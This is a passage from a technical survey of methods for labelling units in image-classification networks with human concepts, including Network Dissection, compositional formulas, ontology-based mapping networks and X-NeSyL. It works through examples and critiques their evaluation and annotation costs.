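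All five of these networks were trained on ADE20K photographs and probed with images from the same dataset. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* applies the procedure to SUN2012 instead. This check is not fully independent because ADE20K takes some of its photographs from the SUN database, as Dalal and colleagues mention. SUN2012's tags are also noisier, which makes a failed label harder to interpret. The fault may lie with the tags, the search engine or the unit, and the activation rate alone is not enough to tell which.

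## Matching units to segmentation masks

If every photograph of a car also shows a road, a search over tags may not distinguish a unit that responds to cars from one that responds to roads. Segmentation masks can distinguish them, because the first unit is active on the cars' pixels and the second on the road's. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for comparing units with masks, and most later work extends it.

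### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues needed masks for many kinds of things, so they merged five annotated datasets, including ADE20K, into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled").

| Kind of concept | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 |
| object | 584 | 491 |
| part | 234 | 854 |
| material | 32 | 1,703 |
| texture | 47 | 140 |
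| colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The classes in the table add up to 1,376, but a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), gives a total of 1,197. The totals may differ because some words count under more than one kind.

A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image. Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym, which should reduce the problem of "closet" and "wardrobe" counting as unrelated classes.

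The method scores each unit in four steps:

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's map.
2. Choose a threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all map positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the masks, filling in values between the original positions by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach T. These form the unit's region M.
4. For each concept with masks L, compute the intersection over union:

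IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums include all images that have labels of the same kind as the concept. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label, and if the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. A unit has to match one concept across the dataset, whereas Xie and colleagues chose new channels for every photograph.

In a small example, a unit's map has four values, 0.3 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.8 and 6.2 in the bottom row. T is 5, and the photograph has 4 by 4 pixels. For simplicity, each value covers a 2 by 2 block of pixels without interpolation. Only 6.2 exceeds T, so the unit's region is the bottom right block, in bold.

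| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sky | sky | sky | sky |
| building | building | sky | sky |
| road | road | **car** | **car** |
| road | road | **road** | **car** |

The region has four pixels. The car has three, all inside the region, so their union is four pixels and "car" scores 3/4, or 0.75. The road has five pixels, one of them inside the region, so "road" scores 1/(4 + 5 − 1), or 0.125. Tags would show only that the image contains a car and a road.

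If a second photograph with four pixels of car and six of road is added, and the unit stays below T everywhere in it, the intersections stay the same but the unions grow. Missing the car in this photograph therefore lowers the score for "car" to 3/8, or 0.375, and the score for "road" falls to 1/14, or 0.07.

The 0.5% rule limits how high a score can be, so the cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it may seem. If the sky covers 20% of all pixels and the unit's region covers 0.5%, their overlap is at most 0.5% and their union at least 20%, so "sky" cannot score above 0.025. Even a unit whose strongest responses were all to the sky would therefore not count as a sky detector. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

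### Do the labels match what people see?

Bau and colleagues tested their labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They showed crowd workers 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They counted only units for which people had already agreed on a description.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed description | Network Dissection's label accepted | Human description accepted |
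|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

In the last layer, the workers accepted the automatic label for about 138 units, or 54% of the layer, and 114 of the 194 units concern objects. In the first layer, 55 of the 57 units concern colours or textures, for which Broden has few words.

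Some disagreements between the method and human descriptions are informative. For one unit in the fourth layer, the method chose "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit the highlighted patches, but the method could not have chosen "horizontal lines" because Broden has no such label.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single units. They multiplied the output f(x) of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation Q, which replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures, each a weighted sum of the original units. Applying Qᵀ before the rest of the network, g, undoes the rotation, since g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so the network's answers stay the same. But the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. If any mixture of units were as easy to name as the units themselves, this number should have stayed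 about the same. The drop is good evidence that training gives individual units some special role, at least in this layer, though it does not show that any particular label is right.

Widening a layer from 256 to 768 units also gave a version of AlexNet many more detectors, with similar accuracy. With 1,024 or 2,048 units, the number of different concepts did not rise much further. This is relevant to the networks that Akkamahadevi and colleagues trained on 50 scenes, where labels became scarce in a layer of only 64 units.

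### Formulas instead of single words

Network Dissection gives each unit one label, even if the unit responds to several things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for formulas that describe a unit by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes, using ADE20K photographs with 1,105 concepts from Broden's annotations. They kept Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold.

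There are too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length. With three ways of attaching a concept ("or", "and" and "and not"), each round of extension has about 33,000 candidates.

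The search can miss the best formula, since two concepts that fit well only in combination may both rank below the top ten. Later work has mainly made the search faster. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, first calculate an upper limit on each candidate's score from the sizes and positions of the masks. They prove that this shortcut never loses the best formula within the beam, though it cannot find formulas that the beam does not reach. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a beam search that sorts candidates by such estimates and stops once the estimates fall below the score of the worst formula it has kept.

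Here, "and" requires both labels on the same pixel, not just in the same image. "Bed and bedroom" therefore marks the beds in bedrooms, while "footboard and chain" marks almost nothing, even in a photograph with both. This makes "and" useful mainly for combining an object with a colour, a part or a scene.

For unit 106, the best single label is "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. Formulas raise the overlap to 0.12 with up to three concepts and to 0.17 with up to ten. The longest formula lists eight places, including pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

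The average overlap across all units rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. This is still a loose fit. If a formula's masks and a unit's region were the same size, they would share only 18% of their pixels at an overlap of 0.099.

Mu and Andreas inspected the longest formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. The other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Twenty-eight of the 88 meaningful units had formulas whose words have no obvious connection, such as "cradle or autobus or fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpret the unit with this formula as a detector of vertical rails, which the dataset does not label. That seems plausible, but a person had to look at the images to come up with it.

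### Why a longer formula can fit better without explaining more

A search that allows up to ten concepts can still return a formula with one, so raising the limit cannot lower the best possible overlap, and an extra concept needs to contribute only a little to increase it. La Rosa and colleagues warn that researchers can artificially raise the score by allowing longer formulas.

Let a formula have intersection I and union U with the unit's region. Attach another concept with "or". Of its pixels that the formula did not already cover, a lie inside the unit's region and b outside. The new overlap is

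(I + a) / (U + b)

which is higher than before whenever a/b is greater than I/U. At an overlap of 0.059, the new concept improves the score if about 5.6% of its newly covered pixels activate the unit. This is eleven times the average rate of 0.5%, so the concept is not irrelevant. But more than 94% of its pixels can leave the unit below the threshold, and the formula would still list it alongside the concept that fits best.

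Exclusions have the same problem. If a formula's overlap is 0.15, adding "and not football field" improves it when the unit is active on fewer than 13% of the removed pixels. Unit 106 could therefore respond to football fields many times more often than to an average pixel and still have a formula that excludes them. The exclusion may mean only that the unit responds less strongly to football fields.

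The search also picks the best of thousands of candidates at each step, so some concepts will enter a formula by chance, especially rare ones that appear in only a few images. Testing the finished formulas on images the search did not use would show how much of the improvement is real.

Mu and Andreas also report that longer formulas distinguish the units better. Only 42% of single labels belong to just one unit, and 15 units share the label "pool table". When formulas can contain up to three concepts, 97% are unique. They take this as evidence that units are specialised, but small differences between units are enough to produce different formulas. For example, "sink or toilet or bathtub" and "sink or toilet or countertop" count as different formulas, although both probably describe units that respond to bathroom fittings.

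Mu and Andreas's best evidence that some formulas capture something the network uses comes from editing photographs. One unit has the formula "(water or river) and not blue" and contributes strongly to the score for "swimming hole". When they made the water in a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same mistake. Another unit contributes to "clean room" and also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". The examples were selected, and each edit affects many units at once, but the formulas predicted errors that a researcher would hardly have guessed. Mu and Andreas caution against treating the formulas as causal proof.

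### Joining the masks of oaks and maples

A class hierarchy can replace some of these lists with a single word, because a program can combine the masks of oaks and maples into a mask for "tree".

Suppose each unit's region has 100 pixels, and the dataset has 100 pixels of oak and 100 of maple. The first unit in the table responds to both, with 45 pixels on oaks, 45 on maples and 10 elsewhere. The second has 90 pixels on oaks and 10 elsewhere.

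| Unit | IoU with oak | IoU with maple | IoU with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| responds to both | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| responds to oaks only | 0.82 | 0 | 0.43 |

"Tree" has the same score for both units, but it is the best label only for the first. Without the hierarchy, Network Dissection would have to label the first unit either "oak" or "maple". A compositional search could find "oak or maple", which has the same overlap as "tree" here, but that label uses two concepts.

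If the dataset also has 100 pixels of birch that the first unit does not respond to, the score for "tree" drops to 90/310, or 0.29, while "oak or maple" stays at 0.43. Scoring against the masks therefore gives a lower score to a word that is too general, but only if someone has annotated the counterexamples.

Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this idea using WordNet's hierarchy. They matched each of Broden's 672 object labels to a particular WordNet meaning, which avoids the errors of matching by spelling alone. They then gave each broader class the combined masks of the classes below it, so the masks for cats and dogs also count for "animal". This raised the number of available concepts to 1,177.

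When Massidda and Bacciu repeated Network Dissection with the larger vocabulary, more than half of the concepts that matched a unit in AlexNet were ones they had added. This count overstates the benefit of the larger vocabulary, because an added concept can duplicate an existing one. In the example they illustrate, "canine" has only "dog" below it and "feline" only "cat". If these are the only annotated animals of their kind, "canine" and "dog" have identical masks and scores, so the extra match adds no information about the unit. In the warehouse experiment, "road" and "transitway" likewise described the same photographs.

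Overlap also gives general classes lower scores because their masks are large. Massidda and Bacciu give the scores for unit 196 of ResNet-18 under two measures, the second of which is recall, the share of a concept's pixels that activate the unit.

| Highest by IoU | IoU | Highest by recall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
| building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
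| roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
| hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

"House" scores three times as high as "building", although every house is a building. This does not show that the unit responds only to houses, because the score also depends on the size of the masks. If the building masks were 32 times as large as the unit's region, "building" would score only 0.031 even if every pixel in the region lay on a building.

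Massidda and Bacciu prefer recall for units that respond to several things, because it does not penalise a concept for leaving part of the unit's region unexplained. But recall favours narrow classes even more than overlap does. When the masks of the lower classes do not overlap, the recall of a general class is a weighted average of theirs, so it can never exceed the highest of them, whereas its overlap score can exceed all of theirs. For the first unit in the oak and maple example, all three labels would have a recall of 0.45, so recall would give no reason to choose "tree".

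Massidda and Bacciu also used the hierarchy to find groups of related units and tested whether the network relies on them. One group in AlexNet has 27 units that match six clothing concepts, such as "shirt" and "sweater". They disabled these units and measured how often the correct scene was still among the network's five best guesses. The rate fell by 0.08 for clothing stores, 0.06 for gift shops and 0.05 for dressing rooms, and few other scenes were much affected. Disabling only the units for "jersey" lowered the rate for clothing stores by 0.05. We would expect a smaller effect from disabling fewer units, so a random group of 27 units would have been a better comparison. Still, the errors were concentrated in scenes with clothes, which suggests that the labels reflect something the network uses.

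### Merging related words with ConceptNet

Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, merge concepts without a class hierarchy. They use ConceptNet, a public network of links between everyday concepts, to turn each concept into a list of numbers. Concepts with similar links get similar lists. They then group concepts with similar lists and use one word to represent each group. For example, "armchair" and "chair" can become one concept.

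Guan and colleagues tried four ways of computing the lists, with each of nine group counts from 160 to 185. Overlap with the units of ResNet-18 improved in all 36 combinations, by 17% to 26%. These are relative gains, so an average overlap of 0.059 would rise to about 0.074 at best.

Part of the gain may have little to do with the meaning of the grouped concepts. If a merged concept has the masks of all its members, it works like an "or" formula that counts as a single word, and such formulas can raise the overlap even when some members fit poorly. Comparing the result with random groups of the same sizes would separate this effect from that of meaning. A group also lacks the logical guarantee of a class hierarchy, since two concepts can be close in ConceptNet without either being a kind of the other. Guan and colleagues observe that less closely related concepts start to merge when there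 are fewer than 168 groups.

They also use ConceptNet to explain individual predictions. For each scene they collect "core concepts", such as bed and nightstand for a bedroom. They then list the concepts whose masks overlap with the units' regions in a photograph and compare that list with each scene's core concepts. In one version of the test, the list covered a larger share of the core concepts of the predicted scene than of the true one for 78.5% of misclassified photographs. But this version counts any overlap, however small, with any unit in the layer, so the list may contain nearly everything annotated in the photograph and describe the photograph more than the network.

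The same concern applies to Guan and colleagues' largest result. They trained a second classifier on the network's internal values and scores based on these lists. Accuracy on ADE20K rose from 52.96% to 67.11%, which they describe as a 26.7% improvement. Computing the scores, as they define them, requires the masks for the photograph being classified. The second classifier therefore receives information people supplied about the image's contents, while the original network had only the pixels.

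### Below the strongest half per cent

All the overlap scores so far use only each unit's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that changing the activation threshold changes the labels, and that networks also use weaker activations in their decisions. They therefore divide a unit's activations into ranges and search for a separate formula for each range.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, report averages for 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with formulas of up to three concepts. Their main subject is masks produced by a model, but they also give results for ADE20K's human-made masks:

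| Activation range | IoU | Share of the unit's region inside the formula's masks | Share of the formula's masks inside the unit's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.322 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 |

The weakest activations have the highest overlap, more likely because they cover more of each image than because they are the easiest to explain. Large regions overlap a good deal by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 30% of the pixels would have an expected overlap of about 0.18, compared with about 0.0025 for two regions that each cover 0.5%. Overlap scores are therefore hard to interpret without the sizes of the regions.

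In the strongest range, where chance probably contributes least, the formulas account for only 18% of the unit's region on average. Some of the mismatch is inevitable, because an enlarged coarse map cannot follow a precise outline. But much of it could also come from responses that the annotations do not describe.

### Where a unit responds and what causes the response

Masks could resolve some ambiguities that tags cannot. In Dalal and colleagues' tag-based experiments, the labels "night_table" and "pillow" both succeeded for unit 3, but the unit might respond to bedrooms in general. In Broden, a scene label covers the whole photograph, so a unit active only on pillows would overlap much more with "pillow" than with "bedroom".

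Masks offer no advantage over tags for units like unit 3, which belongs to a dense layer and produces one number for the whole image. Massidda and Bacciu include dense layers in their analysis by treating that number as a map with a single position. When the map is enlarged to the size of the photograph, it marks either every pixel or none. If unit 3 were active in a bedroom where pillows cover 5% of the picture, "pillow" would score 0.05 on that photograph and "bedroom" would score 1, regardless of which one the unit responded to.

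Even for a convolutional unit, the part of the image where it responds may not be what causes the response. A unit in a late layer could be active on cars only when there is a road around them. To measure this, La Rosa and colleagues propose hiding everything in the photograph except the pixels that match the formula, running the network again, and comparing the unit's activations with the original ones. If a unit labelled "car" is no longer active when only the car is visible, it may depend on the road, although the unnatural look of the edited image could also be the cause.

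## Training classifiers that map activations to ontology concepts

In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) train a small classifier for each ontology concept they want to find, instead of naming single units. This classifier, which they call a mapping network, takes thousands of the main network's activations as input and predicts whether the concept is true of the image. A reasoner then tries to derive the main network's output from these predictions and the ontology. The explanation consists of the facts and axioms that the reasoner needed.

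The main network stays unchanged. Concept induction needs tags for every probe image, whereas a mapping network needs labels only for training and can then identify the concept in unlabelled images.

### Trains with circles in their wagons

The experiments use XTRAINS (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020, *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset*), a collection of 500,000 computer-generated images based on Michalski's trains. Each image shows a simplified train in front of a fragment of a photograph. The wagons vary in length, walls, roof, wheels and contents, and up to 10% of the train's pixels may be missing. A circle inside a wagon stands for passengers, and any other shape stands for freight.

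Every image has 39 yes-or-no labels and eight numerical ones. Some come directly from the program that draws the trains, and a reasoner derives the rest from the ontology. The labels therefore have none of the gaps and spelling problems of ADE20K.

The ontology defines three types of train:

- Type A is a war train or an empty train. A train with a reinforced car (one with double walls) and a passenger car is a war train.
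- Type B is a passenger train or a long freight train. Two long wagons, or three wagons of any length, make a train long, and two freight wagons make it a freight train.
- Type C is a rural train or a mixed train. A train with a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon is mixed.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained one convolutional network per type, each on 25,000 images, using only the type labels. The networks classified about 99% of 10,000 test images correctly. For each concept, the researchers then trained mapping networks on 800 labelled images, validated them on another 200 and tested them on 1,000. A mapping network has either a single node or three small layers, and takes as input the roughly 10,500 activations that enter or leave the main network's dense layers.

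They also looked for smaller inputs by repeatedly discarding the 20% of activations that mattered least to the mapping network. On average, 5% of the activations were enough for similar accuracy.

| Main network | Concept | Accuracy, all activations | Accuracy, selected activations | Activations selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type A | empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| type A | has a reinforced car | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
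| type A | has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| type B | passenger train | 94.9% | 94.3% | 1,107 |
| type B | long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| type B | freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| type C | mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |

### A proof that a train is type B

In one of their examples, the type B network receives an image, i1, and correctly classifies it as type B. The explanation takes four steps:

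1. The mapping networks find that the train is long and a freight train, but not a passenger train. This gives the facts LongTrain(i1), FreightTrain(i1) and ¬PassengerTrain(i1).
2. The ontology has the axiom LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain, so the reasoner concludes LongFreightTrain(i1).
3. It also has the axiom TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain, so the reasoner concludes TypeB(i1).
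4. The reasoner returns the two axioms and the two facts it used, LongTrain(i1) and FreightTrain(i1).

The result must be minimal, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows if any statement is removed. It therefore leaves out the fact that i1 is not a passenger train. An image can have several minimal proofs, since a train that is both a passenger train and a long freight train is type B for either reason.

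De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite evaluated the proofs for each network on 1,000 images of the matching type. All the proofs were correct for 85.5% of type A images, 94.2% of type B images and 90.6% of type C images. Most of the other images had both correct and incorrect proofs.

However, "correct" here means that the mapping networks identified the concepts in the proof correctly, so the test compares the proof with the train rather than with the main network's computation. Because the ontology contains the definitions that determine the type labels, the reasoner can prove that a train is type B if the mapping networks correctly identify it as a long freight train, even if the main network recognised it in a different way.

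The problem arises when the main network gives a wrong answer. Valid reasoning from true facts and a correct ontology cannot lead to a false conclusion, so the reasoner can justify a wrong answer only if a mapping network has misidentified a concept. A researcher might want to find exactly that error, for instance if the main network really did mistake a circle for freight, but the evaluation would count the proof as incorrect.

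De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their proofs do not necessarily represent how a network reaches its output. They describe the proofs as plausible justifications and compare them to the reasons people come up with when asked to explain a choice they have already made.

### Learning the rules from the network's answers

*Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses rules learned by a program instead of a ready-made ontology. The rules connect the concepts read by the mapping networks to the main network's answers. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) reports the rules' fidelity, which is the share of images for which they give the same answer as the main network. Average fidelity ranged from 94.6% to 99.8% across the three networks and three sets of concepts.

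Fidelity to the network is a better target than accuracy on the train's true type, but the two are hard to tell apart because these networks make so few mistakes.

The rules also depend on which concepts the researchers supply. With concepts for whole trains, the program learned that type A means "war train or empty train". With concepts for wagons, it learned:

TypeA ≡ (∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar)

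This version looks quite different but means the same thing. If the train has a passenger car, the second bracket requires a reinforced car, which makes it a war train. If it has no passenger car, the first bracket rules out freight wagons, so all its wagons are empty. The network's answers therefore give no reason to prefer one version over the other.

### Readable without being used

Other researchers call this kind of classifier a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which uses probes on language models, mentions another common criticism, that a probe may itself learn to compute the concept instead of finding it in the network.

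The number of activations a mapping network needs gives some indication of how much computation it does. A classifier with two inputs can hardly compute whether a train is empty on its own, so the type A network must already represent something very close to that. The evidence that the type B network represents "freight train" is weaker, because the mapping network combines 1,247 activations.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also compared concepts that are relevant to a network's task with concepts that are not. They call a concept relevant if, in some circumstances, learning that it is true would allow someone to infer the output. If a train is known to have a passenger car, for example, learning that it also has a reinforced car is enough to infer type A. The mapping networks generally identified relevant concepts more accurately. They identified "has a reinforced car" more accurately from the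 type A network's activations than from the other two networks', which suggests that accuracy depends on what each network has learned and not just on how easy reinforced cars are to see. None of the three networks' tasks depends on whether a wagon has an open roof, and the mapping networks could not reliably identify this concept from any network's activations.

But a mapping network can also detect a concept that is irrelevant to the main network's task. "Long train" is irrelevant to type C, yet a mapping network could detect it from the type C network's activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to a bias in the dataset, where most type C trains are long. The ontology guarantees that mixed trains are long, because they have a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon, and a train with three wagons is long. A mapping network could therefore detect long trains well by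 using activations that indicate type C, even if the main network never computes length.

In another check, the researchers covered parts of 100 images with a grey square and recorded how the mapping networks' outputs changed. Judging by eye, they could make sense of the pattern in 94% of the images. For example, the output for "has a passenger car" dropped when the square hid the wagon with the circle. This shows that the mapping network responds to the right part of the image, but not that the main network's answer depends on the concept.

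### Adding a reinforced car to the activations

To test that dependence, a researcher has to change the concept inside the network and see whether the answer changes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did this with a type A network in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025). For each concept, they took 200 images with it and 200 without, and looked for individual activations that clearly separated the two groups. They selected between 10 and 40 of the network's roughly two million activations.

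While the network processed a new image, the researchers replaced the selected activations with their median values for images that have the concept, or for images that lack it. The ontology determines whether this replacement should change the network's answer. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network responded as expected.

| Concept | Added, answer should stay | Added, answer should change | Removed, answer should stay | Removed, answer should change |
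|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty train | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| has a passenger car | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| has a reinforced car | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| war train | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The results for reinforced cars are the most convincing. Adding a reinforced car should turn a train with a passenger car into type A, but should make no difference to a train that carries only freight. If the activations encoded only "type A", the network's output would change in both cases. The network's responses fit the ontology much better than this alternative, which is good evidence that it uses something like the concept of a reinforced car.

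One reservation is that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose the cut-off for selecting activations that best produced the expected answers on validation images. They were therefore looking for activations with the desired effect, although they measured the final results on other images. The experiment also does not test the type B proof, because it used a different network and does not show that any network combines "long train" and "freight train" in the way the reasoner does.

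Few datasets allow such a precise test. Ordinary photographs, for example, usually come with no rule for deciding whether a kitchen is still a kitchen once the oven is removed. The researchers used XTRAINS because it has labels for the concepts and an ontology that specifies how the output should depend on them. They also tried the method on two real-world datasets, with fewer concepts.

### Building the parts into the model

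Another way to ensure that a network uses named concepts is to give its final stage only those concepts as input. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) does this for photographs of historical monuments. X-NeSyL changes the model, whereas mapping networks, concept induction and Network Dissection explain a network that already exists. A museum could therefore use X-NeSyL to replace an ordinary classifier for architectural styles, but not to explain that classifier's decisions.

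The photographs come from MonuMAI, a citizen science project at the University of Granada. Art experts assigned each of 1,092 façades to one of four styles (Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque) and marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds. An expert knowledge graph links each kind of element to the styles it is typical of, such as horseshoe arches to Hispanic-Muslim and rounded arches to both Renaissance and Baroque. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also wrote a fuller ontology in OWL, but decided they didn't need it for such simple links.

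The EXPLANet model has two stages. An object detector first draws boxes around the elements it finds and gives each a name and a confidence score. The model then adds up the scores for each of the 14 kinds of element, and a small dense network predicts the style from these totals alone.

A correction step called SHAP-Backprop compares the model's use of the elements with the experts' graph. It relies on Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. The graph assigns +1 to an element that is typical of a style and −1 to one that is not. If a detected element contributes S to the score for the style, its misattribution is

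β = max(0, −graph value × S)

In one photograph, a trefoil arch contributes 0.04 to the score for "Renaissance", although the experts consider such arches typical of Gothic buildings. If the façade is Renaissance, β is max(0, 1 × 0.04), or 0.04. The linear version of the correction multiplies the detector's training error by 1 + β, or 1.04, and the exponential version multiplies it by e^β. The correction can use a separate β for each box or the largest β for the whole image.

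The correction only affects the detector, even though the dense network determines how much a trefoil arch counts towards "Renaissance". Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising this second stage but did not try it. Their correction also ignores elements that the detector did not find. In the photograph with the trefoil arch, the contributions to "Renaissance" add up to 0.38, and 0.34 of this comes from absent elements, such as broken pediments and horseshoe arches, so the correction would leave most of the reasons for this score unchanged.

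To measure agreement with the experts, they count the links between elements and styles that differ from the expert graph. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Accuracy | Disagreement with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary classifier (ResNet-101) | 84.9% | not applicable |
| detected elements and expert graph, no trained second stage | 54.8% | not applicable |
| EXPLANet with RetinaNet detector | 90.4% | 0.86 |
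| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN detector | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| the same, linear correction per image | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| the same, linear correction per box | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| the same, exponential correction per image | 88.6% | 1.09 |
| the same, exponential correction per box | 88.6% | 1.16 |

Both uncorrected versions of EXPLANet were more accurate than the ordinary classifier, so basing the decision on named elements did not reduce accuracy here. The linear versions of the correction brought the model closer to the experts, but the exponential versions moved it further away. The test set has only about 218 photographs, so the gain in accuracy from 86.8% to 87.2% corresponds to a single photograph.

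The expert graph performs poorly on its own, which suggests that agreement with it is a questionable target. About 43% of the annotated elements are rounded arches, lintelled doorways or portholes, which the graph links equally to Renaissance and Baroque. A good classifier has to use information the graph does not contain, such as how strongly each element points to one style or the other.

EXPLANet narrows the gap between the concepts that can be read from a network and the concepts it uses, because its second stage receives only the 14 numbers from the detector, not the photograph. But the detector is still a convolutional network, so its confidence in a "trefoil arch" could depend on the surrounding stonework as well as the arch.

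## What the dependence on annotated images does to the explanations

All the methods so far compare a network with something that people have recorded about photographs, but they need different records. Only Network Dissection and the methods that extend it need masks. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) write that earlier ways of naming units require either segmentation, which takes a lot of time and computing power, or concept annotations, which are expensive to acquire. They present concept induction as a way to avoid both.

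| Method | What people have to supply |
|---|---|
| concept induction | the names of the objects in every probe image |
| Network Dissection and compositional formulas | a mask for every concept in every probe image that shows it |
| X-NeSyL | a named box around each architectural element in the training images |
| mapping networks | a yes-or-no label for each concept on about 1,000 images |

Concept induction does not entirely avoid the work of segmenting images. The experiments left out ADE20K's masks but used its object tags, which exist because an annotator traced outlines and named them.

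### What tags cost

ADE20K's tags were still too incomplete for Dalal and colleagues when they wanted to check their error margins, so they paid crowd workers to add more. They divided 1,050 images into 35 batches of 30 and had five workers go through each batch. For every image, the workers ticked whichever of 33 labels applied. Each worker received $5 for a batch, which Dalal and colleagues expected to take about 40 minutes. Before the platform's fees, the payments came to

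35 × 5 × $5 = $875

or about 83 cents per image. Counting each label as a yes-or-no decision, one decision cost about half a cent.

Outlining objects would take far longer than labelling images. An average ADE20K image has 19.5 objects, so 1,050 images have about 20,000. If tracing and naming each object took 30 seconds, one annotator would need about 170 hours. One worker could label all 35 batches in about 23 hours, though with only 33 labels.

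People who tag images quickly miss many of the concepts in them. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark which listed concepts appeared in a photograph and then guess a model's prediction.

| Concepts listed | Median time per image | Share of the concepts present that workers marked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% |
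| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% |

The workers who added tags to ADE20K had about 80 seconds per image, so they may have missed fewer objects. Having five workers also helps, but how much depends on how Dalal and colleagues combined the answers, which they do not explain. If each worker independently noticed 56.8% of the objects, counting every object that at least one worker ticked would catch more than 98% of them, while requiring three votes out of five would catch only 63%. The 98% figure is too optimistic because workers probably tend to overlook the same small objects. Counting single votes also lets in every worker's mistakes.

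Of the 33 labels workers can choose from, 21 are pairs such as "tap and crapper", and it is unclear what a worker should do with a photograph that shows a tap but no toilet. "Road and car" and "road and automobile" are separate labels, although they mean the same thing.

### A missing tag can raise the score

In the market experiment, a false description appeared perfect because a tag for a man on a forklift was missing. In a larger collection, missing tags can even improve a description's score. In the earlier example, a unit has 10 positive and 990 negative images, and a car appears in all 10 positives and 20 of the negatives. Suppose the annotator overlooked half of the cars in each group.

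| | Positives tagged "car" | Negatives tagged "car" | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every car tagged | 10 | 20 | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| half of the cars tagged | 5 | 10 | 0.985 | 0.40 |

The description "contains some car" no longer matches five positives, but it also excludes ten more negatives, because the closed-world reading treats an untagged car as absent. Its coverage therefore rises, while its F1 score falls.

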